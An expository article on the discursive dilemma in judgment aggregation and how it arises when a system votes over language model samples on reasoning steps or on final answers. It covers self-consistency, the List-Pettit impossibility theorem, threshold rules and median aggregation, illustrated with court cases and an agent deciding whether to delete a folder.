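# The discursive dilemma in voting over language model samples: reasoning steps or final answers

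## How a vote among consistent samples can contradict itself

The discursive dilemma occurs when a group takes a majority vote on each of several connected yes/no questions and the results contradict one another, even though every member's own answers are consistent. Legal scholars found the problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. It gave rise to the field of judgment aggregation, in which philosophers, economists and computer scientists study how to combine many sets of verdicts into one. The problem applies to language models because many systems ask a model the same question several times and choose the answer by vote.

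### Samples and votes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) writes this draw as $y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{\prec t})$, where the token at position *t* depends on the prompt *x* and all the tokens before it. A sample is one complete output of this process, usually reasoning steps followed by an answer.

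Two samples for the same prompt can differ because the model's tokens are drawn at random. Each token depends on the ones before it, so two samples that differ by one early word can end in opposite answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token; higher values give less likely tokens a better chance. For voting, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range. The experiments in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* use 0.6 by default and exclude very unlikely tokens.

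The usual way to combine the samples ignores everything except how they end. As *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes it, a program extracts the answer from each response and returns the most frequent one. In symbols, with $y_i$ for the answer of sample *i* and *N* samples in all:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

The sum counts the samples whose answer is *y*, and the formula picks the *y* with the highest count. Machine-learning papers call this procedure self-consistency; answer vote is a plainer name. If the answer can only be yes or no and the number of samples is odd, the most frequent answer is also the majority answer. The same counting works when the voters are different models. In *SLMJury* (2026), for example, the verdict is the label that most of a three-model panel gives.

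*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides each sample into a thinking trace $z_n$ and a solution $y_n$. The final solution is $y^* = \varphi(y_1, \ldots, y_N)$, so the answer vote leaves out the traces. A trace usually contains verdicts on the points that decide the answer. A system could instead take a step vote, which counts these verdicts and derives the answer from the results by logic. The two votes can disagree even when every sample reasons correctly from its steps to its answer, as the standard courtroom example shows.

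### Three judges and a contract

Christian List's online bibliography *Judgment aggregation* (2008) gives the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable (R) if and only if the defendant did a certain action (P) and had a contractual obligation not to do it (Q). All three judges accept this law but disagree about the facts.

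| | P: did the action | Q: had a duty not to | R: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

P and Q are the premises, the claims the answer depends on, and R is the conclusion. The law, "R if and only if P and Q", is the connection rule, which fixes the conclusion once the premises are settled. Each judge's row of verdicts is a judgment set, and the three rows together form the profile, the input to any aggregation method. Every judge's set follows the rule, but the bottom row, which comes from a separate majority vote on each issue, breaks it because the majority accepts both conditions for liability and rejects liability.

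The contradiction arises because the two majorities are made up of different judges. Judges 1 and 2 accept P, judges 1 and 3 accept Q, and only judge 1 accepts both. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose paper *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) gave the problem its more general name, points out that the size of the group doesn't matter. With two premises, the contradiction arises when a majority accepts each premise but only a minority accepts both, and the same can happen with more premises.

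The rule "R if and only if P and Q" combines three conditions: if R then P; if R then Q; and if P and Q then R. Majority voting cannot violate either of the first two, which each link only two issues. If a majority accepted R and a majority rejected P, at least one judge would belong to both majorities and so would accept R and reject P, which no consistent judge does. But the third condition links three issues, and three majorities need not have a member in common. In the table, no judge belongs to all three of the majorities for P, for Q and against R. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) generalizes this, showing that majority voting avoids such contradictions exactly when the constraint on the voters can be broken down into conditions that involve at most two issues each.

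With an "and" rule, the two votes can disagree only when every premise wins a majority but the conclusion does not. If a majority accepts the conclusion, those same members accept every premise, so the step vote accepts the conclusion too.

### The same pattern in three samples

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent, a program in which a language model acts on a computer through tools, is tidying a disk and must decide whether it may delete a folder. Its instructions allow the deletion if and only if the user has authorised it (P) and the agent can reverse it (Q). The system draws three samples from the same model.

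The reasoning in sample 1 is that the user's request to clear out old projects covers the folder and that last night's backup holds a copy, so the agent may delete it. In sample 2, the request also covers the folder, but the backup skipped it, so the answer is no. In sample 3, the backup is good, but the request covers a different directory, so the answer is no. None of the samples contains a logical error, and their verdicts match those of the three judges row by row.

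Counting final answers gives a two-to-one majority against the deletion. Counting steps gives a two-to-one majority that the deletion is authorised and another that it is reversible, and under the rule those two results permit it. Whether the folder is deleted therefore depends on whether the programmer chose to count answers or steps.

The same problem can arise when the voters are not people and have never met. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, argue that it can arise in any group of three or more whose decision divides into at least two smaller ones. The economist Philippe Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, imagines three judges who decided separately and a fourth who must later combine their decisions. The fourth judge has to choose whether to use only their rulings or also their findings on each issue. A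 program that combines independent samples faces the same choice.

The clash is sometimes harmless. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Jane wants it because it is nearby, though she thinks the ribs are better. Lisa wants the ribs for their quality. If the friends voted first on what should count and then on which place does better by that standard, they would choose quality and then the ribs, even though two of the three want the bistro. Nobody would send them to the rib restaurant, because they are pooling preferences, and each person is the authority on her own. The question of whether a backup exists, however, has a right answer. Two samples that differ on it cannot both be correct, and the reasons behind a verdict are evidence about whether to trust it.

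### Many grounds and no majority for any of them

The rule can also join its premises with "or". In another constructed case, a system draws five samples to decide whether to refuse a request for a customer file. It must refuse if at least one of three grounds applies: the file contains medical data, the person asking lacks clearance, or a court order has sealed the file.

| | Medical data | No clearance | Sealed | Refuse |
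|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sample 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sample 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sample 4 | No | No | No | No |
| Sample 5 | No | No | No | No |
| Share of "yes" | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Voting on final answers leads to a refusal, which 60% of the samples support, but voting on steps leads to handing over the file, because the samples reject each ground for refusing by four to one. The gap widens with more grounds. If there are ten and each appears in a different 6% of the samples, 60% of the samples refuse while 94% reject any given ground. The same problem can occur in long chains of reasoning, where an overwhelming majority of samples can accept each step while most reject the conclusion.

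A rule that joins conditions with "and" can be restated with "or". The rule for the folder could equally forbid a deletion that is unauthorised or irreversible, and samples 2 and 3 would then form a majority for refusal, each on a different ground. In both constructed cases, the step vote lets the action go ahead and the answer vote stops it, but the reverse happens in an example from Pettit. The staff of a firm will introduce a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that colleagues are doing their share. One employee believes only the first, another only the second, and a third neither. Two of the three would vote for the clock, but each reason has only one supporter, so a vote on the reasons would keep it out. Which method is more cautious therefore depends on whether the rule requires all of its conditions to hold before the system acts, or only one.

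Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, law professors at New York University, began with an "or" case. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986) they consider a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury. Two of the three judges would reverse the conviction, but on different grounds, so each ground loses by two to one. Kornhauser and Sager find it unfair to uphold the conviction, because two judges hold that the trial was defective and disagree only about the defect. But they also see an advantage in ruling issue by issue, since a court that does so builds up a settled view of what counts as a coerced confession, which helps it treat similar cases alike.

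### Where the names come from

The 1986 article uses the phrase "paradoxical outcome" but not the name "doctrinal paradox". According to Mongin, Kornhauser introduced that name in a 1992 article, and the contract case followed in his 1993 article with Sager. Many accounts, including the online introduction *Paradoxes*, credit the contract case to 1986. The text of the 1986 article supports Mongin on this, although its criminal appeal already shows the same pattern. In the 1993 article, Kornhauser and Sager argued that neither way of counting is always better, and that a court facing the paradox should choose its method openly rather than by habit.

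Pettit renamed the doctrinal paradox the "discursive dilemma". He chose "discursive" because the problem can arise without a legal doctrine, in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, such as the employees of a firm. He chose "dilemma" because he saw the problem as a choice between two options with drawbacks, not a strict paradox. The group can follow its members' conclusions and risk contradicting the premises it accepts, or reason from those premises and risk adopting a conclusion that most members reject.

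When the name changed from doctrinal paradox to discursive dilemma, the problem changed too, a point that Mongin insists on and most of the literature overlooks. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods that each give a coherent result. The discursive dilemma, as List and Pettit formulated it in 2002, is a contradiction within the complete set of propositions that the majority accepts, and it arises without any division into premises and conclusion. Both can occur with samples. A system that votes only on answers or only on steps faces the conflict between methods, while a system that reports the most common verdict on every step along with the most common answer can output a contradiction.

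The pattern was described long before it had either name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* (Gabriella Pigozzi, revised 2025) traces it to the French mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. In 1952 another French mathematician, Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, treated a person's opinion as a system of yes/no judgments on connected propositions. He used the term "Condorcet effect" for cases where the majority produces an outcome that could not have been anyone's opinion, referring to Condorcet's discovery in 1785 that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Guilbaud's Theorem* (Eckert and Monjardet, 2009) reconstructs his argument and shows how close he came to the modern theory.

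### Three ways to aggregate

List and Pettit also proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting, and *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) dates the formal theory of judgment aggregation from their theorem. A system that has to act on its samples must therefore give something up, and three methods are available. The answer vote, known in the theory as the conclusion-based procedure, counts only the final answers and ignores the majorities on the steps. The step vote, or premise-based procedure, counts only the verdicts on the premises and derives the answer from them by the connection rule, even if most samples ended in the opposite answer. Whole-set selection adopts one complete and consistent judgment set for the group, such as the one that differs least in total from the sets in the profile, so the premises and the conclusion are chosen together.

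## Why no voting rule meets every reasonable demand

Issue-by-issue majority voting can contradict itself, and no other rule, even one with a higher threshold, is both as even-handed as majority voting and always consistent. List and Pettit (2002) proved this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, using only the issues P, Q and "P and Q".

### Conditions on a voting rule

The theorem concerns a group of *n* members, where *n* is at least two, and a set *X* of propositions on which they give verdicts. *X* contains P, Q, "P and Q" (written $P \wedge Q$) and the negation of each (written with the sign $\neg$). In the folder example, $P \wedge Q$ takes the place of the conclusion R, because the agent may delete the folder exactly when both premises hold. Member *i*'s judgment set $\Phi_i$ consists of the propositions in *X* that the member accepts. An aggregation rule *F* turns the profile into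 one set for the group:

$$\Phi = F(\Phi_1, \ldots, \Phi_n)$$

List and Pettit assume that each member's set has three properties, and they want the group's set to have them as well:

- It is complete: for every proposition $\varphi$ in *X*, it contains $\varphi$ or $\neg\varphi$.
- It is consistent: it never contains both $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$.
- It is deductively closed: it contains every proposition in *X* that follows logically from those it contains.

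Consistency in this sense is a weak requirement by itself. A set containing P, Q and $\neg(P \wedge Q)$ satisfies it, because the set doesn't contain both a proposition and its negation. If the set must also be deductively closed, it has to contain $P \wedge Q$, which follows from P and Q, and it then contains both $P \wedge Q$ and its negation.

The rule *F* itself must meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: *F* gives a result for every possible profile of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment sets.
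- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap places. For every permutation $\sigma$ of the members, $F(\Phi_1, \ldots, \Phi_n) = F(\Phi_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, \Phi_{\sigma(n)})$.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. Formally, there is one function $f: \{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}$ such that the group accepts $\varphi$ exactly when $f(\delta_1(\varphi), \ldots, \delta_n(\varphi)) = 1$, where $\delta_i(\varphi)$ is 1 if member *i* accepts $\varphi$ and 0 otherwise.

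According to the theorem, no rule that meets these three conditions always produces a complete, consistent and deductively closed set. Majority voting, a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule and a rule that sides with the minority all meet the conditions, so each must fail for some profile.

### The proof

Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. Systematicity means that the verdict depends only on who accepts the proposition, under the same rule for every proposition. Anonymity means that it makes no difference which members those are. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or reject both.

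Suppose that *n* is odd and at least three, and that the members divide like this:

| Number of members | P | Q | P and Q | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (n − 1)/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| (n − 3)/2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Supporters | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n − 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

$P$, $Q$ and $\neg(P \wedge Q)$ have the same number of supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, deductive closure adds $P \wedge Q$, which contradicts $\neg(P \wedge Q)$. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept $P \wedge Q$, because it has rejected $\neg(P \wedge Q)$. Closure then adds $P$, which the rule has rejected.

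With three members, the fourth row is empty and the profile matches that of the three judges. With 101 samples, 50 accept both premises, one accepts only P, one accepts only Q and 49 accept neither, so each of the three claims has 51 supporters.

If *n* is even, half the members may accept P and half reject it. P and $\neg P$ then have equal support, so the group must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. This problem comes from a tie, but the odd case involves no ties, so a tie-breaker would not solve the general problem.

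Systematicity is the condition most open to challenge. It requires that the verdict on each issue depend only on the votes on that issue, which is called issuewise independence, and that the rule treat all propositions alike. Mongin's 2018 chapter *Judgment aggregation* gives little support for systematicity except that many voting rules satisfy it. The later theorems he surveys keep only issuewise independence. They also replace anonymity with the weaker condition that no member is a dictator whose judgments the group always adopts, and add that the group must accept whatever every member accepts. These stronger results hold only where the issues have denser logical connections. The court's issues are connected densely enough if the judges also vote on the law itself, but P, Q and "P and Q" alone are not.

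### Answers that are numbers

Language models often answer with a number, and choosing the most frequent answer works poorly when many values are possible. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) puts the chance that two voters agree at roughly $1/|\mathcal{Y}| + \delta$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers and $\delta$ is a small correlation from shared context. Votes therefore scatter when there are many possible answers. In clinical diagnosis, with more than 100 possible diseases, majority voting improved on the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points.

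For numerical answers, the natural counterpart of a majority vote is the median, the middle value when the answers are sorted. No majority favors a higher or a lower number, and one absurd answer barely moves the median. Franz Dietrich and Christian List show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) that the median has the same problem as majority voting. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

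| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

In each expert's row, productivity times workforce equals GDP, but this isn't true of the median and average rows. The median productivity times the median workforce is 2,756 billion, which is 144 billion less than the median GDP. The product of the averages is 3,090 billion, which is more than the average GDP. If the three experts' rows were three samples from a model, a system that took the median of the final answers would report a figure about 5% higher than a system that multiplied the medians of the steps.

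To show that the fault does not lie with the median or the average in particular, Dietrich and List describe each member's judgments as an evaluation $J_i$, a function that gives every issue *x* a value $J_i(x)$. The set $\mathcal{J}$ contains the consistent evaluations, here those in which GDP is the product of the other two values. They then set six conditions for a rule *F*:

- Universality: *F* accepts every profile of consistent evaluations, so its domain is $\mathcal{J}^n$.
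- Collective rationality: the result is itself consistent, $F(J_1, \ldots, J_n) \in \mathcal{J}$.
- Anonymity: reordering the evaluations in the profile does not change the result.
- Pairwise neutrality: suppose the members in a subgroup *C* all hold *J*, everyone else holds *J′*, and *F* selects *J*. If the two camps exchange evaluations, *F* must select *J′*.
- Issuewise independence: if $J_i(x) = J'_i(x)$ for every member *i*, then $J(x) = J'(x)$, where *J* and *J′* are the results for the two profiles.
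- Reinforcement monotonicity: if one member switches to the group's evaluation, the group's evaluation stays as it was.

Their Theorem 1 is that no rule meets all six demands in a "non-simple" problem, one where some combination of values for three or more issues is inconsistent but removing any one value makes it consistent. A productivity of 106 thousand, a workforce of 26 million and a GDP of 2,900 billion form such a combination, since any two of them are consistent with some value of the third. The same boundary between simple and non-simple problems applies to yes/no issues, as the three-way condition in the contract example showed. The theorem covers any problem in which one quantity depends on two or more others in this way, which includes most calculations a model would set out in steps.

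The median fails only collective rationality, while averaging also fails reinforcement monotonicity. For example, if half the members answer 10 and half answer 20, the average is 15. If one member then switches from 10 to the group's answer of 15, the average rises above 15.

Dietrich and List defend the last two conditions, the most contestable of the six, as protection against strategic voting. A member can manipulate a rule if misreporting can move the group's verdict on some issue towards the member's own view. In the contract case, judge 2 finds that the defendant did the action but had no duty to avoid it. Under a step vote, judge 2's honest report leads to a verdict of liable. If judge 2 falsely denies that the defendant did the action, that premise loses its majority and the verdict becomes not liable, as judge 2 thinks right. By Theorem 2, a rule that satisfies universality can be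 proof against manipulation only if it also satisfies issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. It follows (Theorem 3) that in a non-simple problem, no rule that is proof against manipulation satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality.

### What each way out costs

A system that votes over samples must give up at least one condition. The table lists the main options and what each does with the three samples from the folder example. In that example, the deletion is authorised according to two samples, reversible according to two, and both according to only one.

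| Condition given up | What the system does | Result for the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Issuewise independence | Step vote | Delete |
| Issuewise independence | Whole-set selection | A tie between the three samples' sets |
| Completeness | Answer vote | Keep, with no finding on either premise |
| Completeness | Threshold above two thirds | No verdict on any issue |
| Neutrality between yes and no | Every "yes" needs all the samples | Keep, as unauthorised and irreversible |
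| Anonymity | Keep one chosen sample | Depends on the sample |
| Universality | Issue-by-issue majority, for orderly profiles only | No result |

#### Letting some issues decide others

The step vote violates issuewise independence because the verdict on the conclusion depends on the votes on the premises. List and Pettit call this the priority strategy. It always gives a consistent result if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any mix of verdicts on them is possible. But the result can contradict a unanimous view on the conclusion. In one of their examples, three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so every premise passes two to one, and the step vote approves the sacrifice even though all three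 workers oppose it.

The result also depends on which claims count as premises. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, study rules that take the issues in sequence and let earlier verdicts constrain later ones. If the folder system votes on authorisation, then on reversibility, and derives the answer, it deletes the folder. If it first votes that deletion is not allowed and then that deletion is authorised, it must conclude that deletion is irreversible, although two of the three samples found a good backup. With three or more voters, the result of a sequential majority vote is guaranteed not to depend on the order only if no minimal contradiction among the issues involves more than two of them. A system that votes on each reasoning step before going on to the next uses such a rule, so the order of the steps can change its answer.

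Whole-set selection drops issuewise independence more thoroughly, because samples that change their verdicts on authorisation can change the group's verdict on the backup.

#### Leaving some questions open

The answer vote avoids contradiction by returning no verdicts on the premises. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, points out that it also breaks systematicity, because it treats the conclusion differently from every other proposition. A vote for the deletion implies both premises, so the missing verdicts matter only when the group votes against it. The group then has no finding on what was wrong, which handicaps an agent that should fix the problem.

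Another option is to accept a claim only if a large enough supermajority of samples supports it, and otherwise to leave it open. *When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List, 2006) gives the exact threshold. Let *k* be the size of the largest minimal contradiction that the issues allow, meaning a set of claims that cannot all be true but could be if any one were dropped. If more than $(k-1)/k$ of the samples support each accepted claim, the accepted claims are consistent. Each of *n* consistent samples rejects at least one of the *k* claims in such a contradiction, so there are at least *n* rejections in all. If each claim had more than $(k-1)/k$ support, each would have fewer than $n/k$ rejections and the total would be less than *n*, so the *k* claims cannot all be accepted.

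For P, Q and "P and Q", *k* is three, so a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes. That means all of three samples, at least four of five, or at least 67 of 100. With more claims, a threshold above two thirds can still fail. In List's example, four people each reject a different one of the claims *p*, *q*, *r* and "not all three", so each claim has 75% support even though the four can't all be true. A chain of ten independent steps that together determine a conclusion needs a threshold above 10/11, or about 91%.

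Under a high threshold, the system can also accept some claims without accepting what follows from them. Suppose that 70% of samples accept P, 70% accept Q and 40% accept both. Under a two-thirds rule, the system accepts P and accepts Q but reaches no verdict on "P and Q", because 40% of samples accept it and 60% reject it. The system could add whatever follows from the claims it has accepted and still be consistent, but it would then delete a folder based on an answer that only 40% of samples gave. List notes that only unanimity rules out such gaps in general, but samples seldom agree on everything. He suggests a more modest target for large sets of issues. A threshold above $(k-1)/k$ for some smaller *k* still rules out every contradiction among *k* claims or fewer. This removes the most obvious contradictions, though some that involve more claims may remain.

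#### Making "yes" harder than "no"

A rule can also keep issuewise independence and give a complete verdict if it treats acceptance and rejection differently. Let $m_P$, $m_Q$ and $m_R$ be the numbers of votes needed to accept P, Q and the conclusion, each of which is rejected if it gets fewer. When the group accepts both premises, as few as $m_P + m_Q - n$ members may accept both, and that must be enough to accept the conclusion, so $m_R \le m_P + m_Q - n$. To keep the group from accepting the conclusion while rejecting a premise, $m_R$ must be at least as large as $m_P$ and $m_Q$. Together these inequalities require all three thresholds to equal *n*. Dietrich and List reach the same result for an equivalent set of issues and call the rule questionable, since a single member's dissent is enough to reject a proposition.

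Giving every sample a veto, as a precaution before an irreversible action, makes the group more likely to reject a true premise as the number of samples grows. If each sample independently recognises a true premise 95% of the time, five samples all accept it 77% of the time, twenty samples 36% and a hundred samples less than 1%. The group can also reach a combination of findings that no sample believed. In the folder case, all three samples would be overruled in this way, because the group would conclude that the deletion is both unauthorised and irreversible.

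#### Trusting one sample

If the system always adopts the first sample's verdicts, it is as consistent as that sample, but it gives up anonymity and has no reason to draw the others. List and Pettit mention a milder version for human groups, in which one person has authority only when the votes conflict. A system could likewise let a stronger model or a person decide the cases where the answer vote and the step vote disagree. This also gives up some systematicity, but the samples' votes still decide all the other cases.

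#### Counting on orderly disagreement

Issue-by-issue majority voting gives consistent results when the members can be arranged from left to right so that, on every issue, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List calls such a profile unidimensionally aligned. Suppose that of five samples the first three accept only P and the last two accept only Q. The majority accepts P, rejects Q and rejects "P and Q", just as the third sample does. With any odd number of aligned members, the middle member is in the majority on every issue, so the group's judgments are the same as that member's and are consistent because that member's are.

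The three folder samples do not line up. Sample 1 must be next to sample 2 because both accept P, and next to sample 3 because both accept Q, so it has to be in the middle. But only sample 1 accepts the conclusion, which leaves samples that don't accept it on both sides. For numerical answers, Dietrich and List use a stricter condition called comonotonicity, which requires that, for any two members, one's values all be at least as high as the other's. The experts in their example fail this condition because expert 2 has lower productivity than expert 1 but a larger workforce. Samples might line up if they differed mainly in a single trait, such as how cautiously they read an instruction, but the designer cannot count on this. Some profiles cause no contradiction even without alignment.

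List and Pettit also consider letting the group's set of judgments contain a contradiction, or letting the group accept claims without accepting what follows from them. They reject both options because a group that did either could not use its judgments to guide what it does.

### Which conditions matter for samples

Judgment aggregation theory developed around courts and committees, and some of its conditions express what people owe one another. Slavkovik (2016) observes in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, a set of lecture notes on artificial agents, that the properties we want from a rule for such agents may not be the ones we want in law or politics. The conditions therefore need to be justified again when the voters are samples.

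Among human judges, the reason for anonymity is fairness. Samples have no right to an equal say, but equal weights still make sense if they all come from the same model and prompt, because each sample is then equally likely to be right. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models this situation by giving every agent the same initial beliefs. In that model, a correct answer that is only slightly more likely than the others becomes almost certain to win the vote as the number of agents grows. A system that keeps only one sample loses this benefit. When the voters are different models with different track records, the statistical reason for equal weights no longer applies either, and there is nothing wrong with giving the better model more votes.

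Strategic voting is hardly a concern when samples are drawn separately. Dietrich and List note that whether people exploit a chance to manipulate depends on what they know about the others' judgments and on how much they care about the outcome rather than the truth. Separately drawn samples are generated without information about one another, and misreporting a verdict would bring no benefit. Theorem 3 is therefore not a problem for such samples, and the main argument for issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity no longer applies. It applies again if the voters are agents that can read one another's messages and pursue different goals.

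Without that argument, averaging is an option again in some cases. If a total is the sum of its parts, as with labour and materials in a cost estimate, the average total always equals the sum of the average parts, so the contradiction in the GDP example cannot arise. The remaining problem is practical, because one sample with a misplaced decimal point can change the average a lot while barely changing the median.

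A second defence of issuewise independence, reported in Mongin's *Judgment aggregation*, is that it stops whoever sets the agenda from changing the verdict on one proposition by adding or removing others. This defence applies fully to samples, because a programmer decides which steps to count. If the program treats "authorised and reversible" as a single premise, only one of the three folder samples accepts it. The step vote then forbids the deletion that it allowed when the two premises were separate, even though the samples are the same. One reason to give up independence, however, is that a sample's verdicts on the steps are relevant evidence about whether its answer is right.

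Neutrality is hardest to justify when some mistakes are worse than others. Deleting the only copy of a file is worse than keeping a useless one, so a system may well require more votes to delete a file than to keep it.

Universality matters more for samples than for people, because a committee can talk until its members' views converge, while a program has to handle whatever profile it draws. The theorem assumes that each set of judgments is consistent, and samples sometimes aren't. This doesn't avoid the problem, because, as List and Pettit point out, a rule that fails on consistent sets also fails on a larger domain that includes them. But a program can inspect the whole profile before it chooses a method. It can use the issue-by-issue majority when that is consistent, and otherwise draw more samples, switch to another rule or ask a person.

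Whether the group's verdicts need to be complete and consistent depends on how they are used. A final answer alone cannot contradict itself, but if an agent saves the majority's contradictory findings in a log and consults it later, the log will support both deleting the folder and keeping it.

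## The case for voting on final answers

Engineers adopted the answer vote because it made language models more accurate. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a replacement for greedy decoding, which generates text at temperature zero. Greedy decoding produces a single chain of reasoning for each question, so one mistake can make the answer wrong.

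### How self-consistency works

The prompt contains a few worked examples, so the model writes its reasoning before its answer. The program finds the answer in each sample by looking for a phrase such as "The answer is", and then takes a vote on the answers. The vote estimates which answer *a* has the highest total probability over all the reasoning paths *r* that lead to it, $P(a) = \sum_r P(r, a)$. Wang and colleagues call the path optional and use it only to reach the answer.

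One of their examples is a word problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One sample subtracts both numbers at once, gets nine eggs and answers $18. Another subtracts the three eggs first and then the four, and also answers $18. A third sets up the right calculation but gets the arithmetic wrong and answers $26. The vote returns $18, whereas greedy decoding multiplies the seven eggs she uses by $2 and answers $14.

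The method relies on the hypothesis that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do. A problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so incorrect chains should tend to reach different answers.

The results supported the hypothesis. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Its score rose from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA's algebra questions, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, which tests commonsense reasoning. The much weaker UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the sample, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1% on GSM8K), because the model assigned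 similar probabilities to its right and wrong samples.

### Why count answers rather than steps

Final answers are easier to match than reasoning steps because they are short and every sample that finishes has one. To count votes on steps, a program has to work out which sentences in different samples make the same claim, and some claims appear in only one sample. In the egg problem, only one of the three samples includes the step that 13 eggs remain after breakfast, so that step would get only one vote.

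Even so, the program must recognise that "0.5" and "1/2" are the same answer. Suppose that 30% of samples write the correct answer as "1/2", 25% write it as "0.5" and 45% give the same wrong answer. A vote on the raw text returns the wrong answer, but merging equivalent answers first gives the right one 55% of the vote. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that such merging can make voting correct an error it would otherwise amplify. For essays and other open-ended text, the program would need a reliable test of whether two answers agree, so Wang and colleagues limit their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

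Voting on final answers also lets samples with no steps in common count toward the same answer, as when one solves a geometry problem with coordinates and another with similar triangles.

When samples vote on final answers, a mistake in one step affects the vote only if it changes the sample's answer. Suppose that the user never authorised deleting the folder and that the backup skipped it. A sample that wrongly concludes that the folder was backed up will still correctly answer "no" if it also concludes that the deletion is unauthorised. If the samples voted on steps instead, the same mistake would add a vote for a false premise.

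### The vote converges on the model's favourite answer

As the number of samples grows, the share that gives a particular answer approaches the probability that a single sample gives it. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-High Cost*, use this fact, the law of large numbers, to show what the result $\hat{y}$ of the vote becomes as the number of samples *N* grows:

$$\lim_{N \to \infty} \hat{y} = \arg\max_{a} P(a)$$

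Statisticians call this most probable answer the mode. The number of samples a vote needs to find it reliably depends on the gap $\gamma$ between the probability of the mode and that of the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over *K* independent samples returns the mode with probability at least $1 - (|\mathcal{A}| - 1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. With four options and a gap of 20 percentage points, 200 samples guarantee a probability of at least 94%. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

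The proof also holds when the mode is wrong. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote over five samples is right 32% of the time, and one over 101 samples is right about 2% of the time. A confident vote therefore certifies that the answer matches the mode, not that it is correct, as *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out.

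When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 samples for each of 500 competition maths problems from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting got 45% of the problems right with about 64 samples and barely improved with more, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct sample among the 256. The model solved only 20% of the problems more than half the time, so over half of the vote's successes came from problems where most samples were wrong but were split among different answers.

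This advantage disappears with yes/no questions, because all the wrong samples give the same answer. As more samples are added, a vote on whether to delete the folder converges on the right answer only if each sample has a more than 50% chance of being right. The original argument for self-consistency is therefore weakest for yes/no conclusions like those in the courtroom and folder examples.

### Hard questions on which voting hurts

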